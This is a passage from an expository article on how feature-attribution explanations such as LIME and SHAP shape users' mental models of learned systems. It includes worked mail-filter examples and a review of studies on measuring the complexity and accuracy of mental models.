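# How feature-attribution explanations change users' mental models of learned systems

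## Mental models, machine-learned programs and feature attributions

Feature attribution methods explain the predictions of computer systems that learn their behaviour from data. For each prediction, they assign a score to each part of the input, such as a word in an email, a blood-pressure reading or a patch of a photograph. The score measures how much that part pushed the prediction towards or away from an outcome. Designers show users these scores on the theory that people who know what drove a prediction can better anticipate the system's behaviour and correct it. Psychologists call a person's understanding of how a system works a mental model. Researchers have studied how explanations change users' mental models since around 2010, at first by watching people correct text classifiers and more recently with controlled experiments and computer models of users' reasoning.

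### What a mental model is

A mental model is a person's internal representation of how something works, which the person uses to predict it, explain it and act on it. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, Craik required only that the model give the same outputs as the real thing for the same inputs. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that forecasts tides but looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Philip Johnson-Laird, whose book *Mental Models* appeared in 1983, also required the structure of the model to match the structure of the situation as far as possible. *What are mental models?*, a page on Johnson-Laird's theory, compares such a model to a stick figure, which keeps a person's overall shape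 but leaves out the fingers.

Johnson-Laird was mainly interested in the temporary models people build while reasoning through a problem. Research on learned systems draws more on a neighbouring tradition, which studies people's lasting knowledge of devices and physical processes. Gentner (2002) reviews that work in *Mental Models, Psychology of* and uses home heating as an example. Some people think of the thermostat as a valve, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder and the house warm up faster. In most household systems, the furnace runs at a constant rate and the thermostat only sets the target temperature. Kempton found both models in interviews, and thermostat records from real homes showed matching behaviour. Some families changed the setting twice a day. Others kept adjusting it, sometimes to extremes, which fits the valve model but wastes a lot of fuel in a system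 that doesn't work that way.

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman distinguishes a device from two models of it. The conceptual model is one that a teacher or designer invents to describe the device accurately, and the mental model is the one the user has. The user's model is usually inaccurate and incomplete, but it has to work. Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators and saw them press the clear key several times before each new problem, even on machines that did not require it. The habit took a little effort but spared them from remembering which machines needed clearing. Researchers cannot observe a user's mental model directly, so they build their own model of it from what people say and do.

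Mental models also differ in depth. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional models, which amount to knowing how to use a thing, from structural models, which include how and why it works. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who believes that a computer remembers typed text once somebody presses "save". That belief is enough to predict that switching the machine off without saving will lose the work, but it doesn't help with a machine that won't switch on. Gentner cites an experiment by Kieras and Bovair in which people who had a causal model of a simulated device operated it more accurately, and diagnosed its faults better, than people who had learned only the procedure. *Mental models*, a set of UC Irvine teaching notes, says of structural models in general that people seldom acquire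 them through ordinary use. The structure therefore has to be explained to them.

### Programs without source code

A structural model of a spam filter is particularly hard to form because nobody wrote the filter's rules. An engineer wrote a learning algorithm, which derived the rules from examples of mail. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf et al., 2010) calls the result a machine-learned program. Like any program, it determines what the computer does with future inputs, but it has no source code that a person could read.

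Kulesza and colleagues conclude that only the end user can judge whether such a program is correct. The specialist who wrote the algorithm cannot repair a separate program for every user and does not know where a particular user wanted a particular message to go. Their argument is strongest for personal systems such as mail filters and music recommenders, where the right answer is whatever the user wants. It is weaker for a program that classifies tumours, since a pathologist can check the answer without having trained the program. Where the argument holds, users must debug the program with no training in debugging and, at first, at best a functional model of the program.

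In Norman's terms, a calculator's designer has a conceptual model of it and can print that model in a manual. No such model exists for a machine-learned program until some method extracts one. An explanation is an attempt to provide that model. Explanations vary in soundness (how true they are in what they include) and completeness (how much of the system they cover).

A feature is one piece of the input that the system can use, such as a word for a text classifier, or a song's tempo or key for the music recommender in the 2013 study. A prediction is the system's output for one input. A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the system's behaviour over all inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that features that matter globally may not matter in a given case, and vice versa. For example, a rare surname may determine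 how a classifier labels one message but have little effect on how it labels the rest of the mailbox.

### A mail filter worked by hand

For some learned systems the attribution is simply a matter of reading off the arithmetic. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a prototype mail program, EluciDebug, that sorts messages about hockey and baseball into two folders. Its classifier is naive Bayes, which combines the relative size of the folders with the frequency of each word in them and treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. For a message $d$ in which the word $w_n$ occurs $f_n$ times, the odds of hockey against baseball are

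$$\frac{\Pr(\text{hockey}\mid d)}{\Pr(\text{baseball}\mid d)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{hockey})}{\Pr(\text{baseball})}\times\prod_n\left(\frac{\Pr(w_n\mid\text{hockey})}{\Pr(w_n\mid\text{baseball})}\right)^{f_n}$$

Suppose the filter has learned from six hockey messages and four baseball messages. Based on the message counts alone, the odds of hockey are 6 to 4, or 1.5. Suppose also that the two folders contain the same total number of words, that "canadian" occurs five times in the hockey folder and twice in the baseball folder, and that "inning" occurs seven times in baseball and never in hockey. The classifier adds 1 to every count so that a word missing from one folder does not get a probability of zero there. The hockey-to-baseball ratio for "canadian" is then 6/3, or 2, which is roughly what EluciDebug's display showed for that word. The ratio for "inning" is 1/8.

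A new message contains each word once. The odds that it is about hockey are 1.5 × 2 × 1/8 = 0.375, or a probability of 0.375/1.375 = 27%, so the filter puts it in the baseball folder.

Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to display: 0.405 + 0.693 − 2.079 = −0.981. Each term is a signed attribution, positive if the evidence favours hockey and negative if it favours baseball.

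| Evidence | Multiplies the odds by | Signed score | Score without sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder sizes | 1.5 | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| "canadian" | 2 | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| "inning" | 1/8 | −2.079 | 2.079 |
| Total | 0.375 | −0.981 | 3.177 |

Someone who has the signed column can work out what the filter would do with a slightly different message. Without "inning", the odds rise to 3 and the probability of hockey to 75%. With "inning" still there, two more mentions of "canadian" bring the odds to 1.5 and tip the message into the hockey folder at 60%. (The scores add on the logarithmic scale only. Deleting "canadian" from the original message lowers the probability by 11 percentage points, from 27% to 16%, while deleting it from a message without "inning" lowers it by 15, from 75% to 60%. Its score is 0.693 both times.)

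Users can learn much less from the unsigned column. It ranks "inning" first but doesn't show which folder the word favours, and its total of 3.177 corresponds to nothing in the filter. Such scores are called feature importance, and there is more than one way to compute them. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a study of how people reason from both kinds of score, counts a score as positive when it supports the system's prediction and produces the importance version by setting negative scores to zero. The prediction for the message above is baseball, so "inning" would keep its 2.079, while "canadian" and the folder sizes would become zero. A user who saw these scores would have no reason to suspect that any evidence pointed to hockey.

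### Scores for systems that are not sums

A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has no list of separate terms, one per word, from which to read the scores. A word's contribution may depend on which other words are present, so a method has to construct the scores by changing inputs and observing outputs.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, does this around one input at a time. To explain the prediction for a message, it makes many copies of the message with random words deleted and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple linear rule that predicts the classifier's output from the list of surviving words, choosing the rule to make this weighted error small:

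$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for a copy $z$, $g(z')$ is the linear rule's output for the words left in that copy, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original message $x$. A cap on the number of words in the rule keeps it short enough to read. The rule's coefficients are the attributions. The procedure for images is the same, except that it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

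Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The attributions showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. This reliance was not apparent from the accuracy figure. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

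The method's inventors acknowledge that no linear rule describes the system's behaviour well if it is strongly curved even close to the input. They also acknowledge that the chosen features cannot capture some behaviour. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which no list of present and absent patches can express. The random deletions are a further worry, since two runs may give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of its weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

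Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them the basis of a method called SHAP. SHAP starts from the system's average prediction, which is the best guess for somebody who knows nothing about the input. As the features are revealed one by one, the expected prediction moves at each step until it reaches the actual output. The size of a feature's step depends on which features were revealed before it, so SHAP averages each feature's steps over all possible orders.

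A filter that has learned the hockey phrase "power play" might give hockey a probability of 0.50 when neither word is known, 0.50 for "power" alone, 0.60 for "play" alone and 0.90 for both. If "power" is revealed first, it adds nothing and "play" then adds 0.40. If "play" is revealed first, it adds 0.10 and "power" then adds 0.30. Averaged over the two orders, "power" adds 0.15 and "play" adds 0.25.

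In general, with $F$ the set of all features and $f_x(S)$ the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change that feature $i$ causes when the features in $S$ are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, each fraction is one half, which gives the averages above.

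The scores obey a bookkeeping rule, the summation property: together with the starting value $\phi_0$, they add up to the prediction,

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$$

In the example, 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.90. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) also lists it under its game-theoretic name, efficiency. Many methods could satisfy this property alone, but Shapley values are the only scores that also satisfy two further conditions. First, a feature that never changes the expected prediction, whatever else is known, must score zero. Second, if the system changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score must not fall. Lundberg and Lee derived this uniqueness from older results in game theory, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley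 explanations* (2025) works through it formally.

LIME, with its usual weights, does not guarantee this. A linear rule fitted to the four "power play" outputs with equal weights has a starting value of 0.425 and the same two scores, 0.15 and 0.25, so it predicts 0.825 for a message whose real output is 0.90. Giving more weight to copies near the original narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that close it. These weights are infinite for the complete input and the empty one, so the fitted rule must match the real output for both. This version, Kernel SHAP, computes Shapley values using the same kind of regression as LIME.

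The SHAP scores that users see are generally estimates, because exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The number of subsets doubles with every feature, so twenty features give more than a million. Software therefore samples the subsets, and it usually also fills in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones.

Even an exact score depends on the baseline it is measured from. If features are independent and the system is linear, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its value minus the average value. The mail filter is linear on the logarithmic scale, so the formula applies. If "canadian" occurs 0.1 times in an average message and "inning" 0.2 times, "canadian" scores 0.693 × 0.9, or +0.624, instead of the +0.693 from the hand calculation, and "inning" scores −1.664 instead of −2.079. The starting value shifts from 0.405 to 0.059,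 and the total is still −0.981. Both sets of scores are correct, but the hand calculation compares the message with one that contains neither word, while SHAP compares it with an average message. Users may be surprised that SHAP gives a message without "inning" +0.416 towards hockey for the word's absence.

### How the scores reach the user

The usual display for tables of measurements is a bar chart with one bar per feature. The bar's length shows the size of the score, and its colour or direction shows the sign. Bin Rawshan and colleagues put such bars beside each feature's name and value, and hid the predicted label while participants tried to predict the system's output themselves, a task called forward simulation. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor sees a short list of symptoms behind a flu diagnosis, with sneezing and headache in green as evidence for it and "no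 fatigue" in red as evidence against it.

In text, designers can colour the words in place. For the newsgroup classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues showed bars for the most relevant words and also highlighted those words in the post, green for Christianity and magenta for atheism. Image explanations commonly use a heatmap, a layer of colour over the picture that is stronger where the scores are larger. A two-colour scale can also show whether a score is positive or negative, which brightness alone cannot. Some image displays deliberately omit negative evidence. To explain an image classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues showed only the patches that counted in favour of a class and greyed out the rest of the photograph, which gives viewers an idea of why the class seemed plausible but not of what counted against it.

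EluciDebug has a local display and a global one side by side. Its "Why" panel shows the words of the selected message in a cloud. A word's colour indicates the folder it favours, and its size depends on the ratio between the two folders. In the message above, "inning" (a ratio of 8) would appear in large green letters for baseball and "canadian" (a ratio of 2) in smaller blue ones for hockey. Below the cloud, a bar graph compares the sizes of the folders, and the last line gives the classifier's certainty, based on both the words and the folder sizes. The "Important words" panel covers the whole classifier, with a pair of bars, one for each sport, for every word it knows. Users can drag a bar up or down to change how much the word counts.

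## What makes a mental model complex, and how complexity is measured

"Complexity" can refer to how intricate the system is, how much an explanation shows the user, or how much the user's mental model contains. EluciDebug's classifier uses every word in both folders, its "Why" panel covers a single message, and a user may come away with one belief, such as that messages containing hockey words go to the hockey folder. The three kinds of complexity don't always match. A huge system can have a short explanation, and a user can still form an elaborate theory from it.

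The simplest measure of an explanation's complexity is the number of features it shows. That count treats ten equal scores the same as one large score and nine negligible ones. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread, tells them apart. If $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $p_i=|a_i|/\sum_j|a_j|$ is its share of the total without signs, then

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

In the mail filter's explanation, "inning" accounts for 65% of the total, "canadian" for 22% and the folder sizes for 13%, which gives an entropy of 1.26 bits. Three equal scores would give 1.58 bits. Since $2^{1.26}$ is 2.4, the explanation is about as spread out as one with 2.4 equal pieces of evidence. Entropy ignores signs, so it would be the same if all three pieces of evidence favoured baseball, even though the reader would then have no conflict to resolve.

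Explanations also differ in whether they score single words or pairs of words, a distinction made in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026). When a model checks a claim about somebody called Rodney against a piece of evidence, its answer may depend on the name appearing in both, which no score for a single word can express. Scoring pairs makes the explanation longer, since ten words have ten single-word scores but a grid with an entry for every pairing has a hundred.

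A mental model is more complex when it contains more features, more relations between them, or more kinds of reasoning, whether or not these are correct. For example, the two thermostat models from Kempton's interviews are about equally complex, but one is more accurate.

### Counting what people say

Researchers have to elicit a user's mental model before they can measure its complexity. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list the methods for doing so: interviews, open questions, thinking aloud, teaching the system to somebody else, comprehension scales, prediction tests, drawings and card-sorting exercises. Each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, so the results are difficult to compare. In a review of 88 studies, also called *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak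 and Deroy (2026) found that the type of system and the habits of the research community shaped the choice of method more than theoretical commitments did.

Researchers who use interviews usually write a list of categories, such as "single words" or "probabilities", and mark which ones each person mentions. The number of categories a person mentions is a rough measure of complexity. It depends on how finely the researchers divide the list, and it misses anything people use but cannot put into words. A person who has just read the word "probability" in an explanation may also repeat it without using the idea to think about the system.

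Counting the features that people name is less open to interpretation but doesn't show how they think the features combine. Suppose one user of the hockey filter believes "power" and "play" each count towards hockey, while another believes only the phrase "power play" does. Both have named two words, but they would expect different results for a message about a school play. Researchers have to count relations as well to capture this difference.

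Concept maps, which show topics as points and relations as lines, let researchers count topics and relations separately. *Q&A or Document-Based?* (2026), a study of how screen reader users explore linked documents, found that maps from people who had used a document-based interface contained 67% more topics on average than maps from people who had used a question-answering interface. Their error rate was also lower, at 0.12 against 0.26. But after errors were removed, the larger maps were less interconnected. This may be partly because the number of possible links grows faster than the number of topics. If every topic has links to two others, a map of five topics has half of all possible links, while a map of ten has only 22%.

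The length of a person's explanation is the crudest measure of how complex their mental model is. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) mentions a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues that used the length of people's own explanations of a classifier and how well they predicted its output. Length is easy to record and needs no coders, but rambling also increases it. "It puts the most-liked posts first" may be a complete account of a system, and a person who has no idea how the system works can easily write more than that.

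### Before and after explanations

The 2010 paper on explanatory debugging by Kulesza and colleagues begins with an interview study, which they used to design their prototype. Nine psychology and human-computer interaction students with no machine learning experience received printed transcripts of people looking for errors in spreadsheets. Each transcript segment had one of four labels: Seeking Information, Information Gained, Information Lost or None. The researchers told the students that a computer had chosen the labels, and asked them to correct the mistakes while thinking aloud. After half an hour, the students described how they believed the computer had made its decisions. They did so again after another 20 minutes, this time working on transcripts with explanations.

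Each explanation gave two reasons for the label and two reasons against each of the other labels. Some reasons concerned words or punctuation in the segment itself, and others concerned sequential relationships, in which one segment affects the label of another. For instance, a question mark in segment four might make a certain label more likely for segment five.

Four researchers drew up an initial set of codes for the students' remarks by extending one from earlier work on simpler classifiers. The final set covered remarks about single words, several words, punctuation, whole segments, relationships, probabilities and the elimination of other labels. Two researchers tested it on a complete transcript that they had not used to develop it and reached 81% agreement on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes that both people assigned by the number that at least one of them assigned.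 The index does not correct for chance agreement, and it measures only how consistently the researchers coded the remarks, not whether the students' understanding was correct.

Before the explanations, almost all the students thought the program looked for single keywords. Two mentioned combinations of words, one mentioned relationships, and nobody thought the absence of a word could matter. Afterwards, seven of the nine named sequential relationships, five named word combinations and five implied that the program used probabilities. But the students treated probabilities as fixed rules, and one expected the program to go with "the strongest keyword or situation" every time. Their mental models had become more complex under the coding scheme, but a student with this belief would be surprised whenever a strong keyword was outweighed by several weak ones.

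The students' initial models of the computer were simple, even though they could already think of more complex reasoning. When they described how a program *should* label the transcripts, they mentioned relationships 44 times and elimination 34 times, kinds of reasoning they had not credited the computer with. After the explanations, their opinion of the computer may have changed more than the range of reasoning they could think of.

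However, a researcher, not a computer, had labelled the transcripts, then changed 30% of the labels at random to give the students something to correct. Because there was no learned program to compare the students' mental models with, the study cannot show that the richer models were more accurate. It shows that people who had read about sequential relationships mentioned them when asked soon afterwards.

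The study also had no control group. The students had spent 20 more minutes with the transcripts by the second time they were asked the question, and being asked twice may have prompted longer answers. A second group could have continued without explanations, or with placebo explanations that convey no information, which Mohseni and colleagues proposed as a baseline for such studies. I still would not attribute the increase from one student to seven to practice alone, because the explanations named what the students began to mention.

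### A display that did not change people's minds

An earlier field study, *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007), found mental models that were much more resistant to change. It followed eight office workers in a university's human resources department for six weeks. Screens outside their managers' offices showed estimates of how interruptible each manager was, on a scale from red to green. Statistical models trained on the managers' own hourly reports produced these estimates from signals such as typing, window activity and the sound of talking. One group saw only the colour, while the other also saw up to three features that contributed most to the current estimate, an early form of feature attribution.

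In weekly interviews, the workers listed what they thought the system could sense and explained how it turned this into a colour. They named about as many correct sensors in the last week as in the first (an average of 2.0, down from 2.1), but far fewer wrong ones, so their mental models had become both simpler and more accurate. Their reasons for ruling out sensors were not always good. One worker correctly ruled out cameras for being "too Big Brother", and another wrongly ruled out sound because a conversation in the manager's office had not changed the display.

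The eight workers' ideas of how the system worked hardly changed. Two described a series of yes-or-no rules, two a ranked list of activities, and three a comparison with the manager's average behaviour, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When the interviewer asked why the display might be red while the manager was free, this worker suggested that the manager "hadn't hit the key" yet. This worker was in the group that saw the features, and thought they were the manager's justification for the chosen colour.

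Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the office workers may have met counter-evidence only after their mental models were fixed. Other differences between the studies could explain the contrast just as well. The students answered right after reading the explanations, whereas the office workers had up to a week to forget what they had learned. Except for sound, a sensor that a worker learned about from the display was nearly always missing from that worker's next interview. The students' explanations also spelled out relationships, while the door display listed features and left the workers to guess how the system combined them. Tullio and colleagues themselves consider this a likely reason why the overall structure of the workers' models didn't change. Because only eight people were split between two displays, the lack of a difference between the groups is weak evidence that the features had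 no effect.

### Simple mental models of complex systems

Neither study could show how complex a mental model has to be. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that a complicated system does not require a complicated mental model. In their theory, people can predict an algorithm's behavior accurately if and only if the concept behind it meets the three conditions in the title. They tested this on 25 ways of ranking a social media feed.

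A concept is available if it comes to mind easily when a person looks at what the algorithm does. One of the 25 algorithms ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation. The program is simple, and anyone could apply the rule after hearing it, but people looking at a feed of political posts don't think of commas.

A concept is compact if a person can hold it as a single idea. An algorithm that ranked posts by writing quality or by its inverse, depending on whether a post had more likes than the median, was not compact. A concept with several ingredients can still be compact, since many people bundle likes, replies and views into the one idea of "engagement". Compactness also depends on expertise, since a physician may see one disorder where a layperson sees a list of symptoms.

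The third condition, alignment, requires that the person and the algorithm reach the same answers when they apply the concept. Ranking posts by likes meets all three conditions. Popowski and colleagues violated only the alignment condition by ranking posts by likes and then swapping some of them at random.

The experiment had 1,250 participants in the United States, about 50 for each algorithm. They first studied a feed of 12 political posts, six from the top of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom, and could add more. Nobody told them what the algorithm was. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They got feedback on ten practice questions but not on the 30 test questions. At the end, they described in their own words how they thought the ranking worked.

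Participants chose correctly 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it failed at least one, where guessing would give 50%. They were 79.6% accurate on the hardest of the five algorithms that met every condition and 61.6% accurate on the easiest of the other 20. In a regression, only the combination of all three conditions had a significant effect, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 6.2 beyond the effects of the conditions singly or in pairs.

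One of the five predictable algorithms ranked posts by severe toxicity, using a deep neural network that real platforms use for moderation. Nobody could simulate that network, but participants could predict its rankings by reading two posts and judging which was more toxic. Their mental model can be as short as "toxic posts go to the top" because it relies on their own understanding of toxicity. The algorithm based on commas was a tiny program, yet participants' accuracy in predicting it was within ten points of guessing. These mental models are functional, however, and would not help anybody work out why the network had misjudged a sarcastic post.

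The written descriptions show that the size of a mental model is a poor guide to its quality. Two coders counted the features in them and found that 652 participants had named one, 339 had named two and 130 had named three. Among people whose model was completely wrong, accuracy averaged 55% and varied little with the number of features. More than 50 participants said they had added features after a practice question contradicted their first idea. One began with the time of posting, got a few answers wrong, and ended up with time, replies, retweets, likes and perhaps politics. Most people with such lists never said how the items combined, which made their theories hard to use or refute. Extra features were often attempts to fix a failing model, whereas in the 2010 interviews a longer list of reasoning types looked like progress.

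Good predictions did not guarantee a correct model either. About 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a description that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. In the likes condition, many people credited retweets, replies or views, which all ranked the experiment's posts in the same order as likes. Two participants predicted a ranking by first-person pronouns almost perfectly by marking down posts that were 15 to 17 days old. Rules like these would stop working on posts where the features did not coincide.

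Coincidences of this kind also complicate the test of the theory. In an earlier run, participants predicted a ranking by the ratio of likes to views clearly better than chance, although Popowski and colleagues had classed it as not compact. They traced the result to people using correlated features, and showed in a further experiment that accuracy fell when they chose posts without those correlations. They then dropped the algorithm from the final study, partly because two features fell in a grey area of compactness. This was reasonable, but it means they settled the list of algorithms after seeing some results. They also relied on their own yes-or-no judgements of whether each algorithm met each condition. The large gap in accuracy supports the claim that the conditions matter together, but 25 hand-picked algorithms cannot establish the stronger claim of "if and only if", especially when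 every question compared a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth.

This experiment does not test feature attributions, because participants saw rankings without explanations. Popowski and colleagues suggest that attributions could help make a concept available by directing attention to the relevant features. Highlighting commas, for example, might well have revealed the comma ranking. The algorithm that switched between rewarding and penalizing good writing would be a harder case, because a user could learn from attribution scores that likes and writing quality both mattered and still not see that likes determined whether good writing raised or lowered the ranking.

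## How the accuracy of a mental model is tested

Researchers measure the accuracy of a person's mental model by comparing the person's predictions with the system's output, or the person's account of the system with its actual rules. They can also count the ideas in the mental model, but this doesn't measure whether any of them are right.

In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the output, such as which folder the mail filter will put a new message in. A high score shows that the person can predict what the system will do on inputs like those in the test. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, often with an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For example, they might predict where a message now in the baseball folder would go without the word "inning". This shows whether the person knows how a particular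 change affects the output. Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests with people in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same definitions to language models.

An editing test gives the person a target output and asks for a change to the input that would produce it, such as an edit that would send the message to the hockey folder. It shows whether the person can steer the system. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people forward and editing tasks on small neural networks that rated wines or classified mushrooms from six attributes. Participants who had learned the wine network from a list of weights predicted 72.3% of outputs correctly with the list hidden. They succeeded in 43.6% of the editing trials, where they could change only one attribute. The two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing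 gives 50% on the forward task, while the success rate of random edits depends on how close each wine is to the boundary between the two ratings.

In other tests, people describe the system in words instead of predicting its outputs. They may name the rule, describing how the system decides in general, or give graded reasons for a particular output, earning marks for each reason that matches what the system did. Graded reasons give credit for partial understanding, but the score depends on how the answers are marked. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two coders judged 200 written descriptions of a rule and initially agreed on 173. A brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct even if the writer understood little else. Closed questions are easier to mark. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes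 a study by Wang and Yin that asked people which feature influenced the predictions most and which least.

Finally, people can rate their own understanding. A rating measures their confidence, which affects whether they look for more information, but it doesn't measure whether they are right.

### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose the only words the mail filter uses are "canadian" and "inning", and the messages in a forward test contain each word at most once. Ana believes that the filter sends messages with "inning" to baseball and all others to hockey. Ben knows that the filter starts from the folder sizes and multiplies in the evidence from each word, but he swaps the strengths of the two words. He thinks "canadian" favours hockey by 8 to 1 and "inning" favours baseball by 2 to 1.

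| Words in the message | True odds of hockey | Filter | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5 | Hockey | Hockey | Hockey |
| "canadian" | 3 | Hockey | Hockey | Hockey |
| "inning" | 0.19 | Baseball | Baseball | Baseball |
| Both | 0.375 | Baseball | Baseball | Hockey |

Ana gets every question right, while Ben gets the answer wrong for every message that contains both words. If the researchers ask for the rule, however, Ben describes it correctly and Ana does not. They can also differ on a counterfactual question. Ben correctly predicts that two more mentions of "canadian" would move the message with both words to hockey, but Ana still says baseball. On an editing test, Ana can move the message to hockey by deleting "inning", but she wouldn't know how to do it by adding words. She might still rate her understanding more highly than Ben rates his, because she has never seen one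 of her predictions fail.

Ana's functional model is enough for finding messages, but Ben's structural model would be more useful for repairing the filter once he has learned the correct strengths. Baer and colleagues found this mismatch in practice, where some participants who made accurate predictions still named the wrong pattern.

### When the answer is on the screen

In the original form of forward simulation, participants saw the explanation along with the input. Hase and Bansal point out that this makes the task trivial for many explanation methods. For the message with both words, the signed bars add up to −0.981, and a negative total means baseball, so a participant could get the answer with the words blacked out. Researchers call this leakage, because the explanation reveals the answer that the participant is supposed to work out.

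The problem is worse for SHAP because the starting value and the scores always add up to the system's output, however complicated the system is. A participant could score 100% by adding up the bars that show the scores, then drop to chance once the bars were removed.

Other displays reveal less about the answer. If the bars are unsigned, a participant can't work out the answer by adding them. If a positive score means support for whatever the system predicted, the signs in this example are reversed and the total is +0.981. The total would also be positive for a message the filter put in the hockey folder, so it doesn't reveal which folder the filter chose. But a participant who knows that "inning" counts towards baseball could still infer the answer from its large positive bar.

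One remedy is to remove the explanation before the test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) uses learning programs as students. They receive explanations of a teacher's outputs only during training and are then tested on how well they imitate the teacher. Hase and Bansal did something similar with people by explaining one set of examples and testing on another. Any improvement must then come from something the learner has retained. With people, the test therefore also measures memory, so it may underrate an explanation that users would always have in front of them.

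*Rules or Weights?* shows how much it can matter whether the explanation stays visible during the test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested the same people with and without the explanation on screen. Those who used decision rules for the mushrooms got 78.7% right with the rules visible and 63.9% with them hidden. For those who used weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. The explanations described the whole system and did not show each attribute's contribution to the current case, so participants could not simply add up precomputed scores. Accuracy with rules therefore probably dropped because the rules were hard to remember.

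A second remedy is to show the explanation but design the task so that the explanation alone does not give the answer. Baer and colleagues asked people to classify curves and highlighted the stretch that the classification depended on. A peak in that stretch meant one class and a valley meant the other, wherever the stretch was, so participants had to look at the curve as well as the highlighting. Their scores still combined knowledge of the system with skill at reading the highlighting, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well people can use an explanation that stays on the screen.

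Counterfactual simulation falls between these designs, because the explanation covers the original input but not the altered one. Participants can still predict the new output by subtracting the removed word's score. Removing "inning" changes the mail filter's total from −0.981 to +1.098, which correctly predicts hockey. The same method fails for the filter that learned the phrase "power play". Subtracting the SHAP score for "power" lowers the predicted probability of hockey from 0.90 to 0.75, but the filter's actual output without the word is 0.60. A counterfactual test can therefore identify participants who can only add up scores, provided the system is not itself a sum and the question requires a precise enough answer.

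### What guessing can achieve

Even without leakage, some people will score well by luck. If a participant guesses on 20 two-way questions, the probability of at least 15 correct answers is

$$\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{20}=\frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 2.1\%$$

A score of 15 is therefore fairly good evidence that a participant chosen in advance was not guessing. It is much weaker evidence if the researchers pick the best scorer afterwards, because in a group of 50 guessers, the chance that at least one reaches 15 is about 65%.

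A twenty-question test can also fail to detect real understanding. Someone who can predict the system's output 70% of the time has only a 42% chance of getting 15 or more questions right. A test this short works for comparing the averages of large groups, but it is poor at identifying which individuals understand the system.

Chance is 50% only if the two outputs are equally common in the test. If the system labels 80% of the messages "hockey", a participant who always answers "hockey" scores 80%. Baer and colleagues balanced the outputs to prevent this, as did Bin Rawshan and colleagues. The highest achievable score also varies. In *Rules or Weights?*, the explanation's own predictions matched the neural network's in 90% of cases, so a participant who followed the explanation perfectly would score 90%.

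### Predicting the system by solving the task

People can predict an accurate system's outputs without knowing how it works if they can do the task themselves. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues explained with LIME was 94% accurate on held-out posts. A reader who always recognized the topic would have predicted 94% of its outputs without suspecting that it relied on words from message headers.

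Chen and colleagues analyse this problem formally. They define $f$ as the function that gives the right answer for an input $X$, $g$ as the function that gives the system's output, and $z$ as an indicator of the system's errors:

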